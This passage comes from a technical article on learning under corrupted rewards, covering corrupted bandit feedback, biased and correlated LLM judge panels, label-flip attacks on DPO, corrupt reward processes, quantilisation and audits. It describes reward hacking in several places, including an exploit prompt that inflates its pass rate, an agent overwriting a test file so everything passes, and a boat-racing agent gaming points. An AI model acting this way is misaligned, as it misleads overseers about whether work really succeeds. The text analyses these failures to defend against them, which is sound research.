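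For an exploit, a·θ is the true pass rate and f(a) is the average score. The prompt that appears to solve 80% of the tasks has the highest average score, so its gap Δ is zero, and no value of ρ allows its error of 0.5. An exploit that doesn't raise a prompt to the highest average score can also violate the condition if its error is large relative to the prompt's gap. With d = 10, 1/√d is about 0.32. Leaving out constants, a prompt that is truly 0.4 worse than the best may then score at most about 0.1 too high. For tasks with many steps, Liu and colleagues give a stricter condition, with ρ of order 1/(dH). With H = 20 steps and d = 10 features, that is about 0.005.

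The condition is plausible for a test that developers have checked carefully on good solutions and hardly at all on bad ones, provided that bad solutions still score badly. It is less plausible for learned reward models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that many of these are a linear layer on top of a language model's features. The paper assumes that the true reward depends only on familiar features and that all the reward model's errors involve unfamiliar ones. An agent that generates many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will then tend to select answers whose scores are far too high. Adding a bonus for uncertainty, as OFUL does, would probably make this worse. The paper instead proposes pessimism, which lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers.

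An experiment on an agent could compare the two kinds of error. In one version, the experimenter adds 0.5 to the scores of 200 randomly chosen runs. In the other, the experimenter adds 0.5 every time the agent uses one particular bad prompt. In the first version, regret should level off if the agent keeps retesting its options. In the second, regret should grow in proportion to the number of runs once the agent has found the prompt, even with a corruption-robust algorithm.

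If the agent estimates each prompt separately, the loss should stop growing steadily once the bonus is too small to rank the bad prompt first. If the agent shares information between options, for instance by training a model's weights, the bonus may have to be even smaller to prevent steady growth, because related options receive part of the false credit.

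## Corrupted comparisons and panels of judges

So far the learner has received a number for every choice. Many language agents and training pipelines rely on comparisons instead, in which a person or a model reads two answers and picks the better one. Theorists model this as a dueling bandit. In each round the learner chooses two options, a and b, and sees only which of them won. The usual assumption is that every option has a true reward r, and that

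P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ, the link function, rises with the difference and equals 1/2 when the rewards are equal. A common choice is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Regret adds up the shortfalls of both options, so it stops growing only when the learner pits the best option against itself.

An adversary corrupts a comparison by flipping its label, which uses 1 unit of corruption. In the running example, suppose an agent runs the best prompt (70% passes) and a rival (60%) on the same tasks, prefers whichever passes, and tosses a coin if both pass or both fail. If the two results are independent, the best prompt wins 55% of the comparisons. An adversary can make the prompts look equal by flipping 5% of the labels, always against the best prompt, which takes 10 flips over 200 comparisons. If the agent instead gives each prompt separate pass/fail scores, hiding the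 same gap over 200 runs of each prompt takes 20 false scores, because a false score changes only one prompt's total, while a flip changes both.

### An adversary that sees the pair

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study options that share d features. Their adversary sees both chosen options and the true label before it decides whether to flip, and it can flip at most C labels. The algorithm, RCDB, repeats three steps:

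1. Fit the feature weights to the past labels by maximum likelihood, counting some labels less than others.
2. For every possible pair, add the two estimated rewards and a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between them. Choose the pair with the highest total.
3. Observe the label and give it less weight if the uncertainty about that difference is high, as He and colleagues do for numerical rewards.

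The regret is of order

(d√T + d·C)/κ

where κ is the smallest slope of the link function over the possible reward differences. Di and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better in general, by constructing problems on which every algorithm has regret of this order.

The slope matters because the labels from a lopsided comparison, in which one option wins almost every time, hardly show how much better that option is. With a logistic link, 1/κ is about 9.5 if rewards differ by at most 2, and about 405 if they differ by up to 6. A second algorithm estimates the slope separately for each pair. This removes κ from the √T term, because a learner near the end of training compares good options with each other, and the slope for those pairs is close to its maximum of 1/4. The corruption term keeps its factor of 1/κ because the adversary can use its flips on lopsided pairs.

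If C is unknown, the learner can assume a value of about √T, with the same consequences as for numerical rewards.

### Errors that fade with practice

People who answer many similar questions often get better at judging what they want. In *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2025) therefore ask whether learning becomes easier if the corruption has to shrink over time. In round t, their adversary can shift the reward difference behind a comparison by at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), where ρ lies between 0 and 1, so the total corruption over T rounds is at most of order T^ρ.

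Fading turns out to help very little. Even a learner that knows ρ has regret of at least order

d · max(√T, T^ρ)

which is also the order of the known lower bounds for corruption that doesn't fade, in closely related settings. With ρ = 0.75 and T = 10,000, the errors shrink to a tenth of their initial size by the last round. T^ρ is still 1,000, ten times √T. Only errors that fade at least as fast as 1/√t leave the order of the regret unchanged.

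The proof uses a problem in which the features have small effects on the reward. The adversary hides the direction of these effects by cancelling them, which takes a shift of about T^(ρ−1) per round. This shift is within the limit even in the last round, so the adversary never needs the larger shifts allowed in the early rounds.

Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, RoSMID, matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. It compares its current option with a randomly chosen one nearby and uses the label to estimate which direction increases the reward. It takes smaller steps when ρ is larger. In simulations over 100,000 rounds, its regret grew more slowly than T^ρ for every tested ρ below 1. Smaller steps can increase regret when the labels are uncorrupted. With a step size proportional to T^(−α), where α is at least 1/2, the regret on some uncorrupted problems is at least of order T^α.

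A model judge with fixed weights doesn't improve with practice, so its errors correspond to ρ = 1, where the lower bound is linear in T. Developers often try to compensate by using several judges.

### Several judges per comparison

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, work out how much additional judges help. In each of K episodes (K no longer counts the options), the learner produces one run of its own and one from a fixed reference policy, such as an earlier version of the agent. Each of M judges then picks the better run. An ideal judge would pick the learner's run with probability pₖ*, and judge m picks it with probability pₖᵐ. Every judge has to satisfy

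Σₖ |pₖᵐ − pₖ*| ≤ ω

whatever runs the learner produces. The regret in an episode is the difference between two chances of beating the reference according to the ideal judge, the best achievable chance and the learner's own. Total regret can't exceed K.

If the learner already knows how its actions affect the environment, the best possible regret is of order √(K/M) + ω. The first term shrinks as M grows because the average of M labels has 1/M of the variance of a single label, provided the labels are independent once the two runs are fixed. The second term doesn't shrink, because all the judges may deviate in the same direction.

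A simple example shows that the second term is unavoidable. Suppose the ideal judge prefers one option to the reference with probability 1/2 + ω/K and the other with probability 1/2, while the real judges decide every comparison by a fair coin toss. Each real judge deviates from the ideal by at most ω/K per episode, which is within the limit. The labels contain no information, however many judges there are, so the learner can only guess, and its expected regret is ω/2.

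The table gives √(K/M) + ω for 10,000 episodes, without constants, logarithms or the number of features.

| ω | 1 judge | 4 judges | 16 judges | 100 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 10 |
| 10 | 110 | 60 | 35 | 20 |
| 50 | 150 | 100 | 75 | 60 |
| 100 | 200 | 150 | 125 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,050 | 1,025 | 1,010 |

With four judges, the two terms are equal when ω is 50. Above that, adding any number of judges would reduce the bound by less than half. An ω of 50 is very small, since it means a judge's preference probability is off by half a percentage point on average.

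To achieve this rate, Shi and colleagues average the labels for each episode and again give less weight to episodes about which the learner is uncertain. They contrast this with naive pooling, in which an optimistic learner weights all labels equally and uses a confidence radius that allows only for chance. Its regret can reach the order of

min(ω√K, K)

With ω = 10 this is 1,000, compared with 60 for the weighted method with four judges. With ω = 100 it is 10,000, the largest possible regret. In the bad case, all judges share the same deviation, so averaging doesn't reduce it. The biased labels pull the fit away from the truth, the confidence radius is too small to include it, and optimism keeps the learner on the wrong options. The proof doesn't construct the bad case explicitly. It reduces the problem to a corrupted linear bandit and relies on earlier work for the decisive step, so the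 figures are only rough orders of magnitude.

Additional judges also can't replace additional runs. If the learner has to learn how its actions affect the environment, the regret bound has another term of order √K that doesn't depend on M, because all the judges look at the same run.

### Judges with a constant bias

A constant bias, like a fixed share of false scores, eventually exceeds any limit on the total. If a judge is 3 percentage points too favourable to the longer answer in every comparison, ω reaches 300 after 10,000 comparisons. Adding judges stops helping once the average bias reaches about 1/√(KM), a threshold that shrinks as the run gets longer. For four judges, it falls from 0.5 percentage points at 10,000 comparisons to 0.05 at a million.

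Measured biases are much larger. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that swapping the order of the two answers flipped 32% of verdicts from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 12–15% from several releases of the stronger MiniMax model. A measure of verbosity bias, based on adding harmless filler, fell from 0.55 to about 0.13. Showing the answers in random order turns a preference for one position into noise, which averaging can reduce, but it doesn't affect a preference for length.

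Error rates lead to a similar conclusion. The best judges in the studies below choose the wrong answer in about 8% of benchmark pairs. At that rate, if an ideal judge always preferred the right answer, ω would be about 800 over 10,000 comparisons, or 16 times the level at which further judges stop helping a panel of four. But ω also counts deviations that may do no harm. If the ideal judge prefers the right answer with probability 0.7 and a model judge always picks it, the deviation is 0.3 each time even though the verdict is right.

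### Judges that make the same mistakes

The other assumption, that labels are independent once the runs are fixed, has been easier to test. Researchers record on which items each judge errs, and calculate the average correlation r between the errors of two judges. A panel of n judges then contains about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

independent ones. However large the panel, this number can't exceed 1/r.

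Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority verdict of 100 people as the correct answer. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items and its best member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. Differences in difficulty between items explained only a small part of the gap.

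Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, looked at pairs of answers, which is closer to the dueling setting. Their strongest panel consisted of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each right on 91–93% of pairs. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time, but it was right 93.3% of the time. *SynthAVE* (2026) adds a case from e-commerce, with 21 combinations of model and prompt.

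| Study | Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 open-weight models with 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 frontier models | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 frontier and 5 open-weight models | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 model and prompt combinations | 0.36 | 2.6 |

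Using models from different companies doesn't reliably prevent shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated less across model families (0.34) than within them (0.53). But Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models from different providers shared about as many errors as models from the same provider. Errors were much less correlated between frontier and open-weight models (0.07). Mixing the two adds information but doesn't necessarily improve the verdicts. On the same pairs, the mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three frontier models alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

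Better ways of combining votes haven't solved the problem either. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) shows that weighted majority voting is optimal when errors are independent but can be suboptimal when they aren't. In Kohli's tests, established alternatives closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct answers. Panels can still be useful, and the one in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that panels of three were less biased when their members differed in prompt and rating scale as well as in model, probably because some biases cancelled out.

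Replacing M in the bound with the equivalent number of judges is probably too optimistic, even though it would raise √(K/M) for Kohli's panel from 33 to about 68 over 10,000 episodes. If all judges fail on the same kind of answer, their shared error belongs in ω, where it adds up over the run. Correlated errors also make evaluations look more certain than they are. In up to 28% of the 100-pair samples that Hossain and colleagues drew, one side was significantly better only if they counted every vote as independent.

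### Flipped labels in a fixed training set

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on a fixed set of comparisons. It raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference model. Since the model doesn't choose what to compare, it can't correct an error by exploring, and any defence has to work on the existing data.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers an attacker that can flip any K of N labels (K is now the number of flips). The defender knows an upper limit on K but has no clean labels. The theory covers log-linear models, in which an answer's probability depends on a weighted sum of its features. In these models, a flip always shifts the pair's training gradient by β·v, where v is the difference between the two answers' features and β is a setting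 of DPO. The length of this shift is the same whichever label is correct, so the defender can calculate before training how much harm each flip could do, without knowing which labels are false.

The first defence, Trim-K, discards the K pairs with the largest potential shifts. The second, Soft-Trim-K, keeps them with reduced weight. Let S be the sum of the K largest shifts and δ the largest shift among the remaining pairs. Under Trim-K, the average gradient then differs from that of clean training by at most

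(K·δ + S)/N + K·δ/(N − K)

The first part limits the effect of discarding honest pairs, and the second limits the effect of flipped pairs that are kept. If training stays within a bounded region, the two parts together also limit how far the final model can be from the cleanly trained one, however long training lasts.

The evidence that trimming is worthwhile comes from the experiments, not the guarantee. Without any defence, K flips can change the average gradient by at most S/N, which is always less than the bound for Trim-K. Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of 160,000 comparisons from Reddit discussions and measured how far the resulting model's choices diverged from those of a cleanly trained one. When they flipped the pairs with the largest shifts, trimming reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018 and soft trimming reduced it to 0.064. This is the most favourable case, since Trim-K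 should discard exactly the flipped pairs. Against an attack that steered the model towards a chosen target, both methods needed an extra penalty for moving away from the reference model. Adding trimming to that penalty lowered the divergence only from 0.130 to 0.118.

At attack sizes below 20%, the defence could do more harm than good. Judges that err on 8% of pairs are in that range, so trimming may well make results worse when the false labels come from ordinary judge errors.

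### Shared errors with and without a direction

The theory predicts that when an agent selects its prompts or answers by comparison, a larger panel removes errors that the judges make independently. If nine judges each err on a random 8% of comparisons, the majority is wrong in only about 0.03%, but if all nine err on the same 8%, the majority is wrong as often as a single judge.

The effect of these shared errors on the agent depends on whether they favour one side. In the earlier example, the best prompt wins 55% of comparisons. If the shared errors reverse a random 8% of the labels, it still wins 54%, and the agent learns a little more slowly. If all the reversals go against the best prompt, it wins 47%, and the agent settles on the worse one. An experimenter could plant both kinds of error in panels of one, three and nine judges. With random errors, the agent should eventually find the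 best prompt at every panel size. With errors that always favour longer answers, for example, it should drift towards prompts that produce them, and adding judges or running the experiment for longer should not prevent this.

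## A reward source that lies consistently, and what one verified result adds

A single scorer that is wrong in the same way every time causes the same problem as a panel whose judges all share a bias, because collecting more scores doesn't reveal the error. Bounds based on a corruption budget don't cover such a scorer, because they assume the total corruption is limited and its errors keep accumulating. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) worked out what a learner can still achieve and what further information it needs.

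### The corrupt reward process

Their model extends the Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C_s turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

observed reward in s = C_s(R(s))

The corruption function leaves the reward unchanged in a state where it is reported accurately. In a state with a broken sensor, it might turn every true reward into 1. The function can differ between states but stays the same over time, so the agent sees the same false reward on every visit to a corrupted state. Regret is how much less true reward the agent earns than one that knows the true rewards from the start. A bandit is the special case in which each action leads directly to its own state.

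In one of the paper's examples, an agent trained on the points in a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. It lost every race but scored about 20% more than a winning strategy would have. In the model, circling has a high observed reward and a true reward of zero.

### A world and its mirror image

Everitt and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem for this model. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image:

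1. In the mirror world, each state's true reward is 1 − R(s), and the corruption function first undoes this reversal and then acts as before. The observed rewards are therefore the same in both worlds.
2. A policy that sees the same rewards makes the same choices. In every round its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so if it collects G on average over T rounds in the original world, it collects T − G in the mirror world.
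3. Let M be the highest and m the lowest total that any policy can collect in the original world. The highest possible total in the mirror world is then T − m.
4. The policy's regret is M − G in the original world and (T − m) − (T − G) = G − m in the mirror world. The two regrets add up to M − m, so one of them is at least (M − m)/2.
5. M − m is the regret of the worst policy in the original world. Applying the argument to the world where this difference is largest gives the theorem.

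In the running example, the best of ten prompts passes 70% of its runs and the others pass 60%. In the mirror world, the true pass rates are 30% and 40%, but the test reverses every result, so the agent still sees 70% and 60%. If the agent uses the prompt that stands out in N of its 2,000 runs, its regret is 0.1 × (2,000 − N) in the original world and 0.1 × N in the mirror world. These sum to 200, so its regret is at least 100 in one of the two worlds. Even an agent that knew all the observed pass rates exactly could do no better than toss a coin between always using that prompt and never using it.

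A test that reverses every result is far-fetched, and a developer could rule it out with a few solutions known to be right or wrong. But the agent can't rule it out from the scores alone, so any guarantee requires an assumption about the scorer or information from another source.

### When only a few options are corrupt

Everitt and colleagues next assume that at most q states are corrupt, and that developers may have made certain other states safe. They don't assume that false rewards are close to the true ones, because the errors in their examples are large. They also make the task easy by assuming that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that good states are common. For any δ, at most a fraction δ of the unsafe states have a reward below δ, so at least half of them have a reward of 1/2 or more.

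Even then, two kinds of Bayesian agent fail. One maximises expected observed reward. The other treats observed rewards only as evidence and maximises expected true reward. On some problems with just two corrupt states, both lose 1 − 1/n per round in the long run, where n is the number of unsafe states.

Suppose ten prompts appear to pass 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of their runs. After testing them all, the agent settles on the prompt its prior beliefs favour, say the one at 100%. In one possible world, that prompt really passes 10%, and the one that appears to pass 10% really passes 100%. Only those two prompts have corrupt scores, yet the agent loses 0.9 per run. Retesting doesn't help, because each prompt gets the same scores as before.

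This is a worst-case result. By definition, the agent that maximises expected true reward does as well as any agent can on average over its own prior. The theorem therefore matters most when nobody knows in advance which options the scorer overrates.

### Choosing at random among good options

The Bayesian agents fail because each settles on one option, which may be the corrupt one. Quantilisation instead picks at random among all options with a high observed reward. Jessica Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New paper* (2015) presented it as a framework for agents that tolerate errors in their objective.

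In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent visits all N states, draws one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Suppose at least (1 − δ)N states reach this threshold. At most q of them are corrupt, so the agent draws an honest one with probability at least 1 − q/((1 − δ)N), and its true reward is then at least δ. The average loss per round is therefore at most

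1 − δ · (1 − q/((1 − δ)N))

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/N), which gives

1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

With one corrupt state in 1,000, the loss is at most about 0.06 per round. With two corrupt prompts out of ten, the loss is at most 0.69, which is better than 0.9 but useless when the whole gap is 0.1. The bound also depends on high observed rewards being common, which is a strong assumption for hard tasks.

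The method can still help where the bound doesn't. Suppose the exploit from the earlier section, a prompt that solves 30% of the tasks but appears to solve 80%, is one of 100 candidates, and the next 19 solve 67.5% on average, with the best at 70%. An agent that picks the highest-scoring prompt has a regret of 0.4 per run, while one that draws at random from the top 20 has an average regret of about 0.04. Regret still grows linearly, and one agent in 20 draws the exploit and keeps it.

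Everitt and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, took a random action 10% of the time. Its softmax version chose actions with higher estimated value more often.

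| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantilisation (three thresholds) | Fair draw among the high-reward tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05–0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.67–0.77 | 0.72 |

The last column shows the result expected from a random draw. Quantilisation did clearly worse than that with a single goal tile, and results varied widely between runs in all cases.

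Random actions are much less useful than a random choice of goal. If many actions lead to the corrupt state and only one to a good state, an agent that acts at random usually ends up in the corrupt state. A search that copies its best candidates can create the same problem for a language agent. Once most of the high-scoring prompts are variants of one exploit, a random draw among them will probably pick the exploit. To avoid this, the agent would have to group similar candidates and draw a group at random.

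For answer refinement, the closest counterpart is limiting how strongly the agent selects for high scores. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which stronger selection on an imperfect score must eventually make the answers worse. HedgeTune, its method for tuning the strength of selection, clearly outperformed plain best-of-n in the paper's experiments.

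### Learning about an option from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state's reward only while in that state, so it gets no evidence against a falsely high reward in a corrupt state. With decoupled feedback, the agent can also learn about a state's reward while in another state. For example, a robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower could go to the kitchen and ask someone there whether standing in the shower is useful.

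Suppose two states, A and B, each have a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes 0 in A and 1 in B. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, or both 0 if B is corrupt, or both 1 if A is corrupt. With decoupled feedback, the agent observes rewards for both A and B in each state. If it observes 0 for A and 1 for B in both states, those are the true rewards, because any other pair would require both states to be corrupt.

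In general, the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each one either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, at most q of the observations can be false, so the majority is right. The average regret per round then falls to zero. The proof only shows that this is possible, since the agent explores by random walk. With 100 states, 4 actions and at most 10 steps on average between any two states, the proof's time limit is about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps.

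The result assumes that errors depend on the state the agent observes from, regardless of which state the observation is about. Some faults in agent loops fit this assumption. If an agent overwrites the test file in its workspace so that everything passes, running the original tests on a clean machine still gives the true result, so the clean machine is a safe state. But a weak test that accepts a wrong answer will accept it on any machine, so decoupled feedback helps against tampering but not against weak tests.

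### One audited round

Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, gave language models a single audit, which is about the simplest form of outside information. The models read the history of a game in which exactly one of two options pays a point each round and a source reports the results. The reports are accurate through round 4. After that, the two options may have swapped payouts, the source may have begun to report the opposite of every result, both may have happened, or neither.

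If the options swap and the source is honest, the history looks the same as if they don't swap and the source lies. In both cases, the option that used to win now appears to lose. This is the mirror-image problem again, and more rounds can't solve it. Nik Khah then added one line giving the actual result of round 5 or 6 next to the reported one. Under the rules, a source that starts lying never stops, so if the two results agree, the source is honest.

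The experiment used 64 versions of the game, called worlds, each written in four styles, from a terse log to sports commentary. The models had to answer with one of two letters, without writing out any reasoning. Nik Khah counted the letter with the higher probability as the model's answer. The table shows how often that answer was correct. The figures in brackets are the accuracy when the prompt stated the answer outright, without an audit.

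| Model | Honest source, no swap | Honest source, swap | Lying source, no swap | Lying source, swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 84% (100%) | 76% (96%) | 93% (100%) | 94% (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62% (100%) | 42% (89%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% (96%) | 52% (74%) | 99.6% (100%) | 99.6% (98%) |

The two larger models detected lying sources almost perfectly, but the 72B model also accused honest ones. When the reports hadn't changed, it called the source a liar in 19% of prompts without an audit and in 38% when the source was honest and an audit confirmed its report. The audit helped when the reports had reversed, lowering the rate from 100% without an audit to 58% for honest sources with one.

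Nik Khah discounts that 58% and Llama's false-accusation rates of 26% without a swap and 48% with one. Rules set before the main runs required at least 90% accuracy when the prompt stated the answer, and both models fell short of this for an honest source after a swap. Llama's 26% fails another rule because, when the prompt stated the answer, adding the audit lowered Llama's accuracy from 96% to 71%, below its accuracy with the audit alone. The rules didn't specify whether they applied to each situation or to a model's overall accuracy, and Nik Khah reports both readings. Neither reading excludes the 38% or any of the 32B model's results.

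Irrelevant details affected how often the models recognised an honest source. With no swap, the 72B model was 35 percentage points more accurate when the audit covered round 5 than when it covered round 6. Llama's accuracy depended more on which letter stood for "honest". The same details changed accuracy on lying sources by at most 3.5 points.

A correct diagnosis often didn't lead to a correct choice. In a separate prompt with the same history, Nik Khah asked the models which of two new options was the winner, with only the source's report to go on. When the Qwen models had correctly identified the source as a liar, they still chose the option it falsely reported as the winner more than 80% of the time. Llama did so more than half the time.

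The experiment tested open models from 2024 without the written reasoning that agents normally use. A model that can compare the two numbers step by step may well avoid most of these errors. The results are therefore weak evidence about current agents, and no one seems to have repeated the game with 2026 models.

### Trust and checking in 2026 models

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) is the closest test of newer models. Each of its 324 scenarios has three decisions, in which the model can rely on an imperfect partner, pay to check the partner's work, help the partner or take over. All the probabilities and costs are known, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best action at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 97% of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 5 in 62%.

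Some of the errors resemble those in Nik Khah's game. In one scenario, a partner's success justified keeping the basic contract and a failure justified a stricter one. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Sonnet 5 chose the stricter contract after a success and an even stricter one after a failure. They adjusted in the right direction but were too suspicious in both cases. In 32 scenarios where checking wasn't worthwhile, Sonnet 5 checked in 29 and Gemini in 26. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, skipped 8 of 42 worthwhile checks.

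Sonnet 5 was also poor at learning from ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, the best first step cost slightly more but showed which partner was reliable. Sol took that step every time and Sonnet 5 only once. In seven related scenarios, Sonnet 5 could buy the same information as an explicit audit, and it always did. Developers may therefore get better results by listing audits as a separate action than by expecting an agent to plan informative trials.

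*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured how often models check a teammate over a series of games in which each check costs a coin and acting on a wrong answer can be fatal. With a teammate who was always right, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the 4.6 versions of Claude Opus and Sonnet checked about 60–85% less than versions of themselves with no memory of earlier games. These models can therefore learn to trust an honest source, given a long enough record. But the timing of mistakes affected them more than it should. Sonnet 4.6 directed 57% of its checks at a teammate who had made two mistakes in a row, but only 24% at one whose two mistakes were far apart, about the same as with no history.

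Models also tend to follow sources they have reason to distrust. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Gemma and Qwen models answered multiple-choice questions after reading a prediction from a source with a stated accuracy. They shifted towards the predicted answer even when the stated accuracy was 0%, which should have made them less likely to choose it. Keeping a numerical record of each source's reliability may help. The agents in *BaRe-Mem* (2026) updated their estimates of advisers' reliability after verified feedback, but the estimates still differed from the advisers' actual accuracy.

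### When the source lies only some of the time

In Nik Khah's game, one audit is enough to tell whether a source is honest only because a lying source lies in every round. If a source falsifies a random half of its results, one audit misses the problem half the time and five audits miss it about 3% of the time. If it falsifies 5% of them, a developer needs 59 audits for a 95% chance of finding at least one false result.

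The agent needs even more audits against an attacker who can change any result after seeing the agent's choice. It can't infer anything about the next result from knowing that the attacker left one alone, so it has to rank the options by audited results. Rangi and colleagues prove that on the order of log T audits are necessary and sufficient to bring regret back to order log T, however much the attacker changes. A learner whose scores are all honest needs trials of the same order to rule out bad options, and in the running example even 2,000 trials are barely enough.

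The paper also studies a fixed limit of B audits against an attacker who has a corruption budget C and must act before the agent chooses. Regret is then on the order of the smaller of C and T/√B, ignoring logarithms. With 2,000 runs and 100 audits, T/√B is 200, the largest possible regret in the running example. So although a few audits can expose a consistent fault, replacing the scores with audits would take many more.

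### Judges that are reliable only on some tasks

Many real judges fall between these extremes. A model might grade arithmetic accurately but agree with the user on contested political questions. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) studies a learner that gets scores from several such judges. Each judge's score is the true reward plus random noise and a bias that depends on the task and the chosen option.

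Without audits, the learner can't overcome this bias. Suppose that on some group of tasks, two judges rate prompt A higher and eight rate prompt B higher. Either group could be right, and the scores are the same in both cases, so in one of them the learner loses at least half the gap per task on average. Taking the median or combining the scores in any other way doesn't change this. Ghasemi and Crowley state a slightly weaker bound, a quarter of the gap. Their printed proof mistakenly keeps the biased judges' scores the same in both cases while the honest judges' scores change, but the conclusion follows if the two groups swap roles, as in this example.

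Their algorithm, CESA-LinUCB, uses occasional audits to learn when each judge is reliable. In every round it takes these steps:

1. Predict from the task's features how far to trust each judge on this task.
2. Choose the option with the highest estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, as in other linear bandit algorithms.
3. With probability p, audit the result and compare it with each judge's score. Update the trust model for each judge accordingly.
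4. Add the judges' scores to the reward estimates, weighted by trust.

If the tasks have d features, regret on true rewards is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

√(T·v/p) + d√T + ε·T

Here v measures the complexity of the boundary between tasks on which a judge is reliable and tasks on which it isn't. For a straight boundary, v is d + 1. The last term comes from treating a judge as reliable if its bias is at most ε. With 10 features and 10,000 rounds, the first term is about 1,480 if the learner audits 5% of rounds and 3,320 if it audits 1%. The second term is 1,000, and the last is 300 if ε is 0.03.

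Trusting a biased judge leaves a lasting error in the estimates and makes regret linear, whereas ignoring an honest one only slows learning. This suggests that the suspicion Nik Khah found in the 72B model would do limited harm in an agent that ignores the sources it suspects, as long as it has others. An agent that reverses their reports instead would turn accurate scores into wrong ones whenever it suspected an honest source.

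Ghasemi and Crowley tested the algorithm in a simulation with ten judges. Two were honest, three reversed their scores on about half the tasks, and five gave nearly full marks to everything. The algorithm's regret levelled off near 100, while the regret of learners that used the mean or median score kept growing. The median did worse than the mean, probably because the five judges who gave everything top marks kept the median close to 1 whichever option the learner picked. Auditing about 5% of rounds was enough for the algorithm to learn which judges to trust, but auditing less than 1% was not.

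Describing 80% of these judges as adversarial overstates how hard the test was, since the five that praise everything don't favour any option. The guarantee also requires that nobody can corrupt the audits, which is harder to ensure when agents rewrite their own code. The audits must cover the disputed tasks too. If those make up 10% of all tasks and the learner audits 5% of rounds at random, only one round in 200 produces a useful audit.

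### Where to audit, and what to do with the result

For prompt search, the theory suggests auditing the prompt the agent is about to adopt. The exploit appears to solve 80% of the tasks, but half of all its scores are false passes, so five audits of its runs would miss the problem only about 3% of the time. If the agent has run ten prompts equally often and the other nine have accurate scores, five audits spread at random over all the runs would miss it 77% of the time.

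Dropping a source that fails an audit helps only if the agent has something better to rely on. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that answered questions with accurate search results, with misleading ones and with none. Qwen2.5 7B scored 44.8 out of 100 with accurate results, 22.3 with none and 4.7 with misleading ones. GPT-4o fell from 52.7 without results to 2.8 with misleading ones. Rejecting the misleading results would have helped both of these fairly old models, but neither would have matched its score with accurate results. When only the early results were misleading, the Qwen model recovered to 39.1.

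Nik Khah's second question suggests that putting an audit in the agent's prompt isn't enough, since a model can identify a lying source and still follow it. Having the surrounding program drop or reweight the scores is probably safer. Weight training uses only the rewards, so an audit has no effect there until somebody corrects or removes the false ones.

An experimenter could adapt the game to a prompt optimiser. In one group of runs, the scorer starts reversing its results halfway through. In the other, the tasks change so that an accurate scorer produces the same results. Without audits, the optimiser should make the same choices in both groups, however long it runs. With one audit, it should keep its old prompt if the scores are reversed and switch if the tasks have changed. The second group is needed because an optimiser that rejects every surprising score would also choose correctly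 in the first.

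## Language models refining their own answers against a model judge

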